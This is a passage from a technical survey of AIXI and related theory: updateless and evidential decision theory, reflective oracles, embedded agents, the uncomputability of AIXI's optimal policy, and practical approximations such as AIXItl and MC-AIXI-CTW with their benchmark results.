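An agent does not have to be updateless to pay in a symmetric game. Whichever way a coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. People who pay always gain $9,900 and people who refuse always get nothing, which seems to favor the updateless theory. But an evidential agent that expects to act the same way on both results would pay too.

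Another objection is that an updateless agent's choice can depend on beliefs it held before it knew anything, and there is no agreed account of what those beliefs should be. A reader of Nesov's post illustrated this with "No-mega", which pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you initially expect to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so the best policy is to pay if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent uses this initial p even after it meets Omega.

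### Predicting actions and percepts together

An agent that treats itself as part of the world needs a model of its own actions. The simplest way to give AIXI such a model is to apply Solomonoff's weights to programs that generate both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Joint AIXI reweights each hypothesis by how well it predicted both the agent's actions and the percepts, so it follows action-evidential decision theory.

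Wyeth and Hutter show that this can spoil its predictions. Their example uses a very simple rule: the percept is a single bit that always copies the agent's last action. AIXI's own mixture learns this easily, because its weights do not depend on the actions. But on some infinite action sequence, the joint mixture never learns to predict the copied bit reliably, and the probability it assigns to the whole percept record tends to zero.

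The result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI picks its own, and nobody has shown that it would ever pick such a sequence. The assumption is there because none of joint AIXI's hypotheses describes the process that produces its actions, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about those actions.

Solomonoff's normalisation partly fixes the problem, because the normalised joint mixture learns every deterministic computable environment that keeps responding, even if an adversary picks the actions. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for random environments.

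### Reflective oracles

An agent can predict itself properly only if one of its hypotheses behaves as it does. AIXI's hypotheses are ordinary programs, which cannot behave like AIXI. Giving the hypotheses access to a more powerful device usually makes the agent more powerful too, so they still cannot reproduce its behavior.

A reflective oracle stops this escalation. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Given such a program T and a number q, it answers whether the probability that T outputs 1 is greater than q.

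A reflective oracle can handle a program's queries about itself without contradiction, because it may answer at random when the probability in question exactly equals the query's threshold q. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A fixed answer of yes makes the probability 0, and a fixed answer of no makes it 1, so both are wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

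Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that such oracles exist. They used one to build reflective AIXI, an agent whose candidate environments may query the oracle. The agent's own policy is computable with the same oracle, so the candidate environments include some that contain other agents of the same kind. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this agent but note that it still has unlimited computing power.

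### Sink or swim

Wyeth combined reflective oracles with a joint model of actions and percepts. His self-reflective AIXI chooses its next action by the expected reward given the history and that action. It predicts its later actions from the same mixture it uses to predict percepts, rather than assuming that it will choose them well.

Learning to predict its own actions can help a cleaning robot avoid a dangerous room. Suppose entering the room is worth 10 if the robot works properly and −20 if it malfunctions, and radiation there makes it malfunction half the time. An agent that assumes it will control its later actions values going in at 10. An agent that has learned to predict itself values going in at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so it stays out.

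The same caution can be a handicap. In an example that Wyeth credits to the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, an agent wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. AIXI plans to jump and then swim. If arriving is worth 1, staying 0.6 and drowning 0, a self-predicting agent jumps only if it assigns a probability above 0.6 to swimming. If it starts at 0.5, it stays and never collects evidence that it would swim. Wyeth sees a trade-off, because an agent that plans ahead sequentially can trust itself to swim but cannot learn that something may interfere with its actions.

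Wyeth proposed a theorem that an agent's policy is nearly optimal if the true environment is deterministic and the agent is nearly certain that it is running its own policy there. He later added a note calling the theorem "currently broken". The proof needs accurate values for actions the policy would not take, and the agent may underestimate them. Wyeth thinks a special kind of oracle might rescue the result, but he doubts that it is true as stated.

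In the swimmer example, near-certainty about its own policy can fail to help the agent evaluate other actions. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it is following its own policy, which is to stay. To evaluate jumping, it has to condition on an action that this policy never takes. That rules out the 99% hypothesis, so the value of jumping depends entirely on the remaining 1%, which may predict that the agent sinks. If it does, the agent estimates that staying is best and stays, as the 99% hypothesis predicted.

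Something similar may happen if the agent reads its own source code. It would become almost certain of its next action, so the values of the other actions would depend on very improbable hypotheses. These probabilities never reach zero, so the values stay defined, but Wyeth leaves open whether they would be sensible.

### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the joint approach for worlds with several agents. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that gives joint probabilities for one agent's actions and percepts. The agent updates the weight of each universe after every action and percept. To choose an action, it removes the mixture's predictions of its own behaviour, keeps the probabilities ρ(e | h a) for the next percept, and finds the best policy under those probabilities. The paper calls this policy the embedded best response.

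This is action-evidential decision theory. The paper gives two reasons to prefer it to the causal version. It allows new forms of cooperation, and current AI models that predict sequences estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The second reason is about convenience and doesn't show that evidential choices are better. The paper sets policy-evidential theory aside as hard to formalise for agents that act repeatedly.

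The prisoner's dilemma illustrates how evidential agents can gain by cooperating. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A causal agent that thinks the other will cooperate with probability p values cooperation at 3p and defection at 4p + 1, so it always defects. An evidential agent that thinks the other will act as it does with probability r values cooperation at 3r and defection at 5 − 4r, so it cooperates if r is above 5/7. Against an exact copy, r is 1, so both agents cooperate and get 3 each, while two causal agents would get 1 each.

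Solomonoff's weights favour such similarities from the start. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two unrelated agents of this size needs about 2,000 bits to describe them. A universe with two copies of one agent needs little more than 1,000, because the program can reuse the first description. This shorter description gives the universe far more initial weight. The paper proves that under these weights an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. The agent's percepts can still show that the other agents differ from it.

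The paper also proves that the agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe, with the agent in it, has positive weight. It meets this condition in two ways, first with reflective oracles and then with a new construction called the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can consult.

The embedded agent remains close to AIXI in that it takes the same actions as an ordinary agent certain of the single environment ρ(e | h a), though it arrives at those probabilities differently. It also cannot make a percept depend on what it would have done at another history, so it would still refuse Omega's request after tails.

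### What an updateless AIXI would need

An updateless AIXI would consider environments that can depend on what the policy would do at any history, including histories that never occur. Its best deterministic policy is easy to define, but choosing the best action at each history separately may not produce that policy.

Suppose the agent sees "1" or "2", depending on a coin flip, and the environment then checks which action the policy would choose after each. If both actions are "stag", the reward is 10. Otherwise it is 2 for each action that is "rabbit". A policy that chooses "rabbit" in both cases gets 4. Changing only one action lowers the reward to 2, so each action is the best one given the other, although changing both would raise the reward to 10. In game theory terms, the histories are players who all receive the same reward, and choosing "rabbit" in both cases is a poor equilibrium.

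Randomness causes a second problem. In an ordinary environment, an agent loses nothing by tossing a coin between two equally good actions. But suppose the environment queries the policy twice at the same history and gives a reward of 1 if the two actions match. A policy that always picks the same action earns 1, whichever action it is, while a policy that tosses a coin for each query earns only 1/2 on average. Agents built on reflective oracles cannot simply avoid randomising, because the oracle sometimes has to answer at random.

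The agent could draw a complete deterministic policy at the start and use it for every consultation, but this may take an infinite amount of information because the policy has infinitely many entries. It could instead draw each entry when the environment first queries it and store the result. This fails if the environment gets stuck on one step and queries infinitely many entries, because the agent may then be unable to recover the results and keep its later actions consistent with them.

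A different oracle might supply whole policies at random. The usual proof that a suitable oracle exists relies on a fixed-point theorem for compact spaces, which roughly means spaces where probability cannot escape to infinity. Distributions over infinitely many policies do not form such a space under the natural definitions. The proof works for finitely many players with finitely many moves, so it covers the stag game but not an agent whose histories can have any length.

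## Why can the optimal policy not be computed?

Expectimax describes how to find AIXI's best policy, but no program can carry out the calculation. Genewein and colleagues call this "the big crux" and note that the intelligence measure based on AIXI is also uncomputable. The universal mixture is only part of the problem, because finding the best policy is already hard when the agent knows its environment and the environment has finitely many states.

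### Planning in a known model

In a Markov decision process, where the agent can see the current state, a policy needs one action for each state and step. With 100 states and 50 steps, the policy has 5,000 entries, which backward induction fills in one at a time. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that finding an optimal policy in this setting is complete for P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. This means that the program's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and one can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it.

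If the agent can't see the state and gets only observations that depend on it, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The usual question is whether some policy earns more than a given threshold within a given number of steps. For runs not much longer than the description of the model, this question is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, point out that this remains true even if actions can't change the hidden state and only gather information.

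The same question about action sequences is probably easier. An appendix to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) reviews results on agents that receive no observations and so can only follow a sequence. For these agents the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class where a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete, because a program can check a sequence efficiently by calculating the probability of each state after each action and adding up the expected rewards. P lies inside NP, which lies inside PSPACE, and complexity theorists expect each class to be strictly larger than the one before.

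A logic puzzle illustrates why action sequences and policies differ. The puzzle is a list of conditions on variables that can be 0 or 1, such as "x is 1 or y is 1" and "x is 0 or y is 0". One condition is chosen at random and hidden from the agent, which sets the variables one by one and earns a reward of 1 if the chosen condition holds. An action sequence is certain to earn 1 only if it meets every condition. Finding such a sequence is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

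If a coin sets every other variable and the agent sees each toss, a policy is certain to earn 1 only if it meets every condition after every series of tosses. Such a policy exists if there is a value of the first variable such that, for every value of the second, there is a value of the third, and so on, that meets every condition. Deciding whether this holds is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. The agent's maximising corresponds to "there is", and the averaging over percepts corresponds to "for every". With the two conditions above, if the coin sets x and the agent then sets y, the policy "make y differ from x" always earns 1, while the best fixed choice of y earns 3/4 on average.

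Part of the difficulty is that a policy can take too long even to write down. With two possible observations at each of 50 steps, it has more than 10^15 entries. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers only policies with a short description. Finding the best of these is complete for NP^PP, a class that is contained in PSPACE and that theorists expect to be smaller than PSPACE.

Planning is harder when the environment is described very compactly. In *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) note that for some compact descriptions, finding the optimal policy provably takes more than polynomial time. This matters for AIXI because its candidate environments are programs, and a program of a few lines can generate an enormous number of states.

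All these problems can be solved given enough time, but over an infinite horizon some of them become undecidable, meaning no program gives the right answer in every case. The 2025 appendix notes that this happens even without observations, so it affects action sequences as well as policies.

### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in their definitions.

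"Program p halts" means that there is a number k such that p has stopped after k steps. A program can check any particular k by running p for k steps, so it can confirm that p halts by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If p never halts, this search never ends. Questions with a single "there is" in front of something checkable make up the level Σ1. Questions with a single "for every" make up Π1, where a program can confirm a no but not always a yes. Questions in both levels make up Δ1, and they are computable because a program can search for a yes and a no at the same time.

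One level up, Σ2 contains questions of the form "there is … such that for every …", and Π2 contains questions of the form "for every … there is …". For example, "p halts on every input" is in Π2, since it means that for every input there is a number of steps after which p stops. Δ2 contains the questions that are in both Σ2 and Π2, which are the limit-computable ones.

Whether program p halts while program q runs forever is limit computable. A third program runs both and starts by guessing no. If p halts first, it changes its guess to yes, and if q halts later, it changes back to no. It changes its guess at most twice, and its last guess is right, but while q is still running, nobody knows whether a yes is final.

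The levels above Δ2 are defined using a halting oracle, which determines whether a given ordinary program halts. A program with this oracle can confirm that an ordinary program p fails to halt on some input by checking each input in turn.

| Level | What a program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1 (computable) | Give the right answer and stop | Does p halt within 1,000 steps? |
| Σ1 | Confirm a yes | Does p halt? |
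| Δ2 (limit computable) | Make guesses that eventually stay right | Does p halt while q runs forever? |
| Π2 | Confirm a no, with a halting oracle | Does p halt on every input? |
| Δ3 | Make guesses that eventually stay right, with a halting oracle | Does p halt on every input while q does not? |

Δ4 needs a stronger oracle, which also answers halting questions about programs that use a halting oracle. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because that is the highest level an ordinary program can approach.

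### Estimating the mixture

A program can approximate the universal mixture from below by running all candidate programs in parallel and adding each candidate's weight to a total once it has output the percepts in question. The total never falls, but a candidate that has output nothing for a long time may still add to it.

To predict the next percept, the agent divides one such total by another. Suppose candidates with a total weight of 0.10 have reproduced the history so far, and candidates with 0.06 of this weight go on to give a reward of 1. The estimated probability of that reward is then 0.06/0.10 = 0.6. If a slower candidate with weight 0.05 then finishes reproducing the history and gives a reward of 0, the estimate falls to 0.06/0.15 = 0.4. The next slow candidate may raise it again. The estimates converge, so the prediction is limit computable. For Solomonoff's predictor M, Leike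 and Hutter prove that no program can always approach the predictions steadily from one side.

M's predictions can't be computable, because another program could then use them to write a sequence that M predicts badly. At each step, this program would write 0 if M gave 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Each bit would then have a probability of at most 1/2, so the first t bits would have a probability of at most 2^(−t). But M includes the program that writes this sequence. If that program has weight 2^(−500), M must give the first t bits a probability of at least 2^(−500) for every t, which is impossible once t exceeds 500.

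Dropping every candidate program that eventually stops responding would make the mixture harder to compute. Whether a program produces output forever is a Π2 question, since for every n there must be a time by which it has written its n-th symbol. Leike and Hutter show that on some universal machines, the version of M without the programs that stop is not even limit computable.

### An environment that simulates AIXI

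Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal machine supplies its weights. Suppose some program did compute an optimal policy π*. An environment μ could then run this program to find out what AIXI would do, and reward only departures:

- While all the agent's actions match π*, the reward is 0.
- From the first action that differs, the reward is 1 forever.

This μ is computable, so it has some positive weight w_μ in the mixture. When AIXI acts in μ, it follows π* and gets reward 0 at every step. By on-policy convergence, the value it expects from its own policy approaches the true value, which is 0, so at some history h this expected value drops below w_μ.

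But μ has predicted every reward correctly, so its posterior weight is still at least w_μ. If the agent departs from π* at h, it gets the maximum value of 1 in μ and at least 0 in every other environment. Departing is therefore worth at least w_μ, and

w_μ ≤ value of departing at h ≤ V_ξ^{π*}(h) < w_μ

The middle inequality holds because π* is optimal. The chain is a contradiction, so no program computes π*.

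The dogmatic prior does not conflict with this result, even though it makes AIXI follow a computable policy. An agent with that prior is only certain to follow the policy while it expects more than ε reward from doing so. In an environment that gives 0 reward for following the policy, this expectation eventually falls to ε or below.

The theorem also covers agents with a fixed lifetime. Leike and Hutter show that no single program can take the lifetime as input and return the best policy for every lifetime, although for any one lifetime the best policy is a finite table that some program contains.

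### Ties between actions

The simulation proof doesn't rule out computing an ε-optimal policy, one whose value is within ε of the best at every history. Departing from π* gains at least w_μ, but w_μ may be far less than ε. Accepting a small loss makes planning easier because the agent no longer has to compare two values that are equal or almost equal.

This problem arises even in a known, computable environment. Suppose the first percepts encode a program p, and the agent then pulls one of two levers. Each lever normally gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. But if p halts after k steps, this probability is higher by 2^(−k) for the left lever if p outputs 0, or for the right lever if p outputs 1. Running p for long enough gives both probabilities to any desired accuracy.

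Still, no program can choose the better lever every time there is one. If some program could, one could write a p that runs that program on p's own case, then outputs 1 if the program chooses left and 0 if it chooses right. The better lever would then be the one the program didn't choose. A program can choose correctly in the limit by starting with left and switching to right if p outputs 1.

With a tolerance of 0.01, the agent only has to run p for seven steps. If p is still running after that, the levers' values differ by at most 2^(−8), about 0.004, so the agent can pull either one.

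Leike and Hutter prove more generally that if the best achievable value is at level Δn, there is an optimal policy at level Δ(n+1) and an ε-optimal one at level Δn. An exact choice between actions can involve checking both whether one value is strictly greater than another, which is a Σn question, and whether it is at least as great, which is a Πn question.

They also construct an environment in which an optimal agent answers Π2 questions. The observations specify a program n. Action β then gives a reward of 1 at every step. Action α does the same, but with a probability that is the sum of 1/2 if program n halts on input 0, 1/4 if it halts on input 1, 1/8 if it halts on input 2, and so on. The two actions tie exactly when program n halts on every input, so an agent that prefers α in ties takes α only for such programs.

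This result depends heavily on the rule for breaking ties. Action β is never worse than α, so an agent that breaks ties in favor of β can always take β and be optimal without answering any question about halting. The lever example holds under any tie-breaking rule, but it shows only that the policy is uncomputable.

How hard it is to get within ε of optimal depends on the universal machine. Leike and Hutter construct a mixture with weight 1/2 on an environment where, once the observations have picked out a program, α gives 1/2 forever. Action β gives 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise the environment stops responding. The rest of the mixture has weight 1/8. If the program halts, β is better by at least

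1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 − 1/8 = 1/8

If the program doesn't halt, α is better by at least 1/2 × 1/2 − 1/8 = 1/8. Any policy within 1/9 of the best value must therefore choose the right action, which solves the halting problem.

A dogmatic prior can make a near-optimal policy easy to compute. With ε = 0.01, the policy "always pull R" is within 0.01 of optimal at every history it can produce, because the agent expects almost no reward if it deviates, and a one-line program computes this policy. Being close to AIXI's optimum therefore means little if the prior's weights are bad.

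### Infinite horizons and the table of bounds

An infinite horizon adds a difficulty only for the iterative value, which counts the rewards in a history only if the history never ends. With the recursive value and rewards that are never negative, looking further ahead can only add reward, so a program can extend its horizon step by step as its lower bound on the total reward rises.

With the iterative value, looking further ahead can also remove reward, as in the earlier example of an action that gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment. The agent can know that a reward will count only if it knows that the environment will keep responding forever, which is a Π2 question.

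Leike and Hutter derived the following upper bounds in 2015:

| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment that never stops | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| AIXI, recursive value | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| AIXI, iterative value, fixed lifetime | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| AIXI, iterative value, discounted rewards | Δ4 | Δ3 |

Each source of difficulty raises the bound by one level. Replacing a known environment with the universal mixture raises it from Δ1 to Δ2, requiring an exactly optimal policy raises it to Δ3, and combining an infinite horizon with the iterative value raises it to Δ4. With the recursive value, an ε-optimal AIXI is therefore limit computable (Δ2) even with an infinite horizon.

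The later journal version uses the recursive value throughout and fixes a proof about the iterative value, but the bounds for AIXI stay the same.

The lower bounds are weaker. The papers' abstracts state that AIXI is not limit computable. For the iterative value with discounting, the papers prove this for some universal machines, on which even computing an ε-optimal policy requires deciding Π2 questions. For the recursive value, they prove only that computing AIXI requires solving the halting problem on some machines, which a limit-computable policy can do. This leaves open whether an exactly optimal AIXI with the recursive value might be limit computable. It would be if, for instance, ties occurred at only finitely many histories, because a program could store the right actions for those histories in a table.

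### Guesses without a useful error bound

A limit-computable policy has an anytime algorithm, a program that gives an answer whenever it is stopped. For AIXI with the recursive value, such a program could work in rounds. In round k, it runs the first k candidate programs for k steps each and estimates the value of each action up to k steps ahead. It keeps its current choice unless another action has an estimated value higher by more than a set margin. The estimates converge, so the choice at a given history changes only finitely often and ends up close to optimal.

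Small losses can add up over many steps, so the agent has to become more precise over time. It might allow a loss of ε/2 at its first step, ε/4 at its second and so on, for a total of at most ε. Leike and Hutter note that the tolerance can shrink towards zero at any computable rate without making the policy harder to approximate. They conclude that settling for an ε-optimal policy is not much of a restriction.

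However, nobody can tell in general when the algorithm has reached its final choice. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, call a function estimable if a program can calculate it to any precision chosen in advance. A program can approximate a limit-computable function only "to arbitrary but unknown precision".

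One can always calculate a bound on the error by assuming the worst about every candidate still running. But a candidate that runs forever without output always stays in this calculation, so the bound may stay large even after the estimate has become accurate. No method can fix this on the machines where every ε-optimal policy solves the halting problem. If a program could calculate how long to wait at each history, it could wait that long and then output the final action. The policy would then be computable, which contradicts the result for those machines.

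Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can approach from below the best achievable value at the start of the agent's life. The utility function must be continuous, never negative and itself approachable from below. This is stronger than limit computability because each of the program's estimates is a lower bound on the value. The property can fail if rewards can be negative, and updating on a history often destroys it. Wyeth and Hutter say that their result does not directly improve the one for ε-optimal AIXI. Even at the first step, lower bounds on the values of two actions don't determine which action is better, because the smaller bound may still rise above the larger one.

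Limit computability is enough for some guarantees about learning. Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn enough and otherwise acts like AIXI. In every computable environment, it does as well on average in the long run as the best policy for that environment, provided that its horizon grows more slowly than its age. Its definition uses optimal policies, which are only known to be at level Δ3. Leike and Hutter replaced them with nearly optimal ones and got a limit-computable agent with the same guarantee.

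### Leaving ties to an oracle

An agent can also choose optimally without finding out whether two actions tie. Wyeth and colleagues do this with a reflective oracle, which may answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. To choose between α and β, they construct a program that outputs α with probability

1/2 × (1 + value of α − value of β)

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer. Both actions are then optimal, so the agent acts optimally without ever learning whether there was a tie.

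The resulting policy is exactly optimal, and the method works for any environment whose probabilities a program with access to the oracle can calculate to any chosen precision. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so an ordinary program can approximate the policy's action probabilities in the limit. This doesn't lower the Δ3 bound for AIXI, because the method changes the mixture. It requires probabilities that sum to one, so the oracle assigns the missing probability to possible outputs.

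The construction is meant to let several agents learn about one another. In game theory, the grain-of-truth problem is to find a class of strategies that includes the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies from that class the others use. Ordinary computable strategies fail for the reason given in the simulation proof, which is that a player who could compute an opponent's choice could also act against it. The strategies computable with a reflective oracle do form such a class.

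Wyeth and colleagues prove that some limit-computable strategies based on Thompson sampling let players learn to respond almost optimally to each other in every computable multiplayer game, even if they don't know the rules. For any ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of the best response to the others approaches 1 over time. All the players must use the same oracle, and an ordinary program can approximate their strategies only to an unknown precision.

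## What can be computed instead?

An agent that approximates AIXI on a real computer has to reduce the computation needed for both the sum over programs, which gives the probability of each percept, and the search over futures, which uses those probabilities to find the best action.

Each step of look-ahead multiplies the number of possible histories by the number of actions and by the number of percepts. A full expectimax tree of depth m therefore has

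(|A| × |E|)^m

leaves, and the calculation needs a reward total and a probability at every one of them. With 2 actions and 2 percepts, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 leaves at depth 10 and about 10^12 at depth 20.

The sum over programs becomes finite if the agent ignores programs longer than l bits and stops each of the others after t steps. That leaves on the order of 2^l programs. Hutter calculates that choosing one action then takes time of order

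(|A| × |E|)^m × 2^l × t

The two costs multiply, so with a ten-step search and 20-bit programs the first two factors alone come to about 10^12.

Hutter considers this agent useless in practice. In chess, it would match or beat any program that searches every line to a fixed depth in time t, but it would need 2^l times as long. Programs that search every line in a reasonable time are very poor players. Good chess programs search selectively, which a full expectimax tree does not allow.

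### AIXItl: choosing among policies that can prove their worth

Hutter's second construction, AIXItl, compares policies directly instead of searching a tree. Each policy is a program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle, and it can plan in any way that fits within those limits.

AIXItl has to find the best policy, but the values of policies are uncomputable. Hutter therefore has each program output an action and a number in every cycle. The number is an estimate of how much reward the program would earn if it chose all the actions from then on. A program that always output a million would win every comparison, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their true value in the universal mixture, whatever the history, though they may underestimate it.

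The algorithm works as follows:

1. Go through all strings up to a length of l_P bits and check whether each is a proof that some program never overstates its value. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program takes more than t steps, stop it and set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

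The programs need AIXItl's past actions as input, as well as its percepts, because most of them would have acted differently at some point. Excluding those programs would be a mistake, since one of them may still choose the best next action.

It isn't obvious that any useful program has such a proof. Hutter argues that a program can approach the best achievable value from below. To make this work at every history, he doesn't divide by the total weight of the surviving environments. That weight is the same for every policy, so leaving it out doesn't change their order. A program can run this calculation for a fixed number of steps, then output its current estimate and the corresponding action. The estimate provably never exceeds the program's actual value, and it approaches the best value as the number of steps grows.

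AIXItl takes time of order 2^l × t per cycle, plus a one-off time of order l_P² × 2^(l_P) to check the proofs. With l = 100, each cycle takes about 10^30 × t steps. If proofs can be up to l_P = 1,000 bits long, checking them takes about 10^307 steps. Hutter expects checking the proofs to take much longer than a cycle, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

By his optimality theorem, AIXItl's claim at every history is at least as high as that of any program within the limits l and t that has a proof of at most l_P bits. Hutter calls this being "effectively more or equally intelligent", but a high claim doesn't guarantee a high reward. Suppose policy P can earn 5 by waiting now and collecting at the next step. It claims 5 now and 0 at the next step, which is allowed because 0 is not an overstatement. Policy Q correctly claims 1 at both steps. AIXItl follows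 P first and then switches to Q, so it may end up with only 1 even though its claims were at least as high as those of P and Q throughout.

Hutter discusses a related problem with switching policies, which is that a policy may steer towards situations that only it can handle. Taking over somebody else's chess game halfway through is hard for the same reason. He expects little trouble when the task consists of separate episodes, since AIXItl can then change policies between them. He also notes that some policies may act well but be unable to justify their actions with a high claim, and that others may make valid claims whose proofs are too long or don't exist.

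AIXItl uses the whole history and AIXI's full class of environments, but excludes policies that are too long, too slow or too hard to prove anything about. Hutter grants that this seems to move the problem of artificial intelligence to a different level, but he considers it progress to have reduced it to a computational problem.

### MC-AIXI-CTW: a mixture that fits in memory

Because of the factor 2^l, AIXItl can run on toy problems at best. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation. It approximates the search of the full tree with Monte Carlo search, and the sum over programs with context-tree weighting.

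Context-tree weighting predicts a sequence one bit at a time. A single model in its mixture is a small tree of questions about the most recent bits. For example, it might ask whether the last bit was 1 and, if not, whether the one before it was. Each series of answers leads to a leaf, which counts the zeros and ones that have followed that context before. After a zeros and b ones, the leaf predicts a 1 with probability

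(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

With one zero and three ones, this is 3.5/5 = 0.7.

The mixture includes every such tree that looks back at most D bits. D = 2 gives 5 trees, D = 4 gives 677, and D = 5 gives 458,330. Veness and colleagues used values of D from 32 to 96. As in Solomonoff's mixture, trees with shorter descriptions get more weight.

The method doesn't need to go through the trees one by one. It stores a single full tree and gives each internal node the probability

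1/2 × (prediction from this node's own counts) + 1/2 × (product of the probabilities of its two children)

The first half covers all models in which the tree ends at this node, and the second half covers all models in which it branches further. The value at the root is exactly the weighted sum over all trees, and updating it after a new bit takes time proportional to D.

When an agent uses the trees, the context includes the bits of its own actions, but the trees don't predict those bits. As in AIXI, the actions therefore never count as evidence about the environment.

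This mixture leaves out most of the environments AIXI considers. If D is large enough, it can learn any environment in which the next percept depends by a fixed rule on only the last few steps. Veness and colleagues prove that the total squared prediction error then grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. But a 96-bit context covers just 24 steps in a small grid world with 4 bits per step, and fewer than 4 steps in their version of Pacman, with 26 bits per step. Older events affect the predictions only through the counts. In the task of remembering a digit for 1,000 steps, the digit would drop out of the context long before the agent needed it.

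### Sampling the tree

The search half of MC-AIXI-CTW, called ρUCT, builds a small part of the expectimax tree by simulating possible futures. At each history already in the tree, it picks the action with the highest sum of two terms. One is the action's average return so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the other is a bonus for actions it has tried less often:

C × √(log T(h) / T(ha))

T counts the visits to a history h or to an action a at that history, and C sets how much the search favours less-tried actions. The program then samples a percept from the context trees. Once the simulation leaves the part of the tree built so far, it continues with random actions to the search horizon, and the program updates the averages along the path.

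The tree branches on percepts as well as actions, so the agent plans a policy. The context trees also learn from simulated percepts as if they were real, so planning takes into account what the agent would know at each later step. The program undoes these changes to the context trees at the end of each simulation. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the values of the full expectimax tree for the same mixture and depth.

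The Pacman agent has 4 actions and 65,536 possible observations, so a full tree of four steps would have 2^72 leaves, about 5 × 10^21, even without counting different rewards. Veness and colleagues instead ran between 500 and 5,000 simulations per move.

They tested the agent on eight small problems, where it had to learn the rules from experience. It reached optimal or nearly optimal performance on all of them. They also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that tries each possible next action and continues at random:

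| Problem | Steps of experience | Search time per step | Reward per step, tree search | Reward per step, simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
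| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The tree search makes a large difference only in Extended Tiger. In the ordinary Tiger problem, one door has a tiger behind it and the other has gold. The agent can listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of −1 and the right answer 85% of the time. Once it has heard enough, the next action is to open the correct door, and the simpler planner values this correctly. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting down and must stand up before opening a door. The simpler planner assumes that it will act at random after standing up and so will probably open the wrong door at some point. Its score of −0.97 is about what an agent would get by sitting and listening forever.

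Veness and colleagues suggest that the two planners otherwise scored about the same because an accurate model matters more in these problems than planning several steps ahead. The results are therefore good evidence for the context trees and weaker evidence for the search.

Pacman was a harder test, with about 10^60 possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill. It kept improving with more experience and more simulations.

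In the learning runs, the agent's horizon was only 2 to 12 steps. An experiment whose benefits come later than that looks worthless to the agent, so it also had to take random actions while learning. These random actions replace AIXI's calculation of when exploring is worthwhile. Because the search depth is fixed, the horizon also moves forward with each step, so in the waiting game the agent would collect its reward only if a random action happened to collect it.

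Veness and colleagues say that the agent would do badly wherever good predictions need a very large context tree, and they doubt it could handle real images or sound.

### Asking better questions about the past

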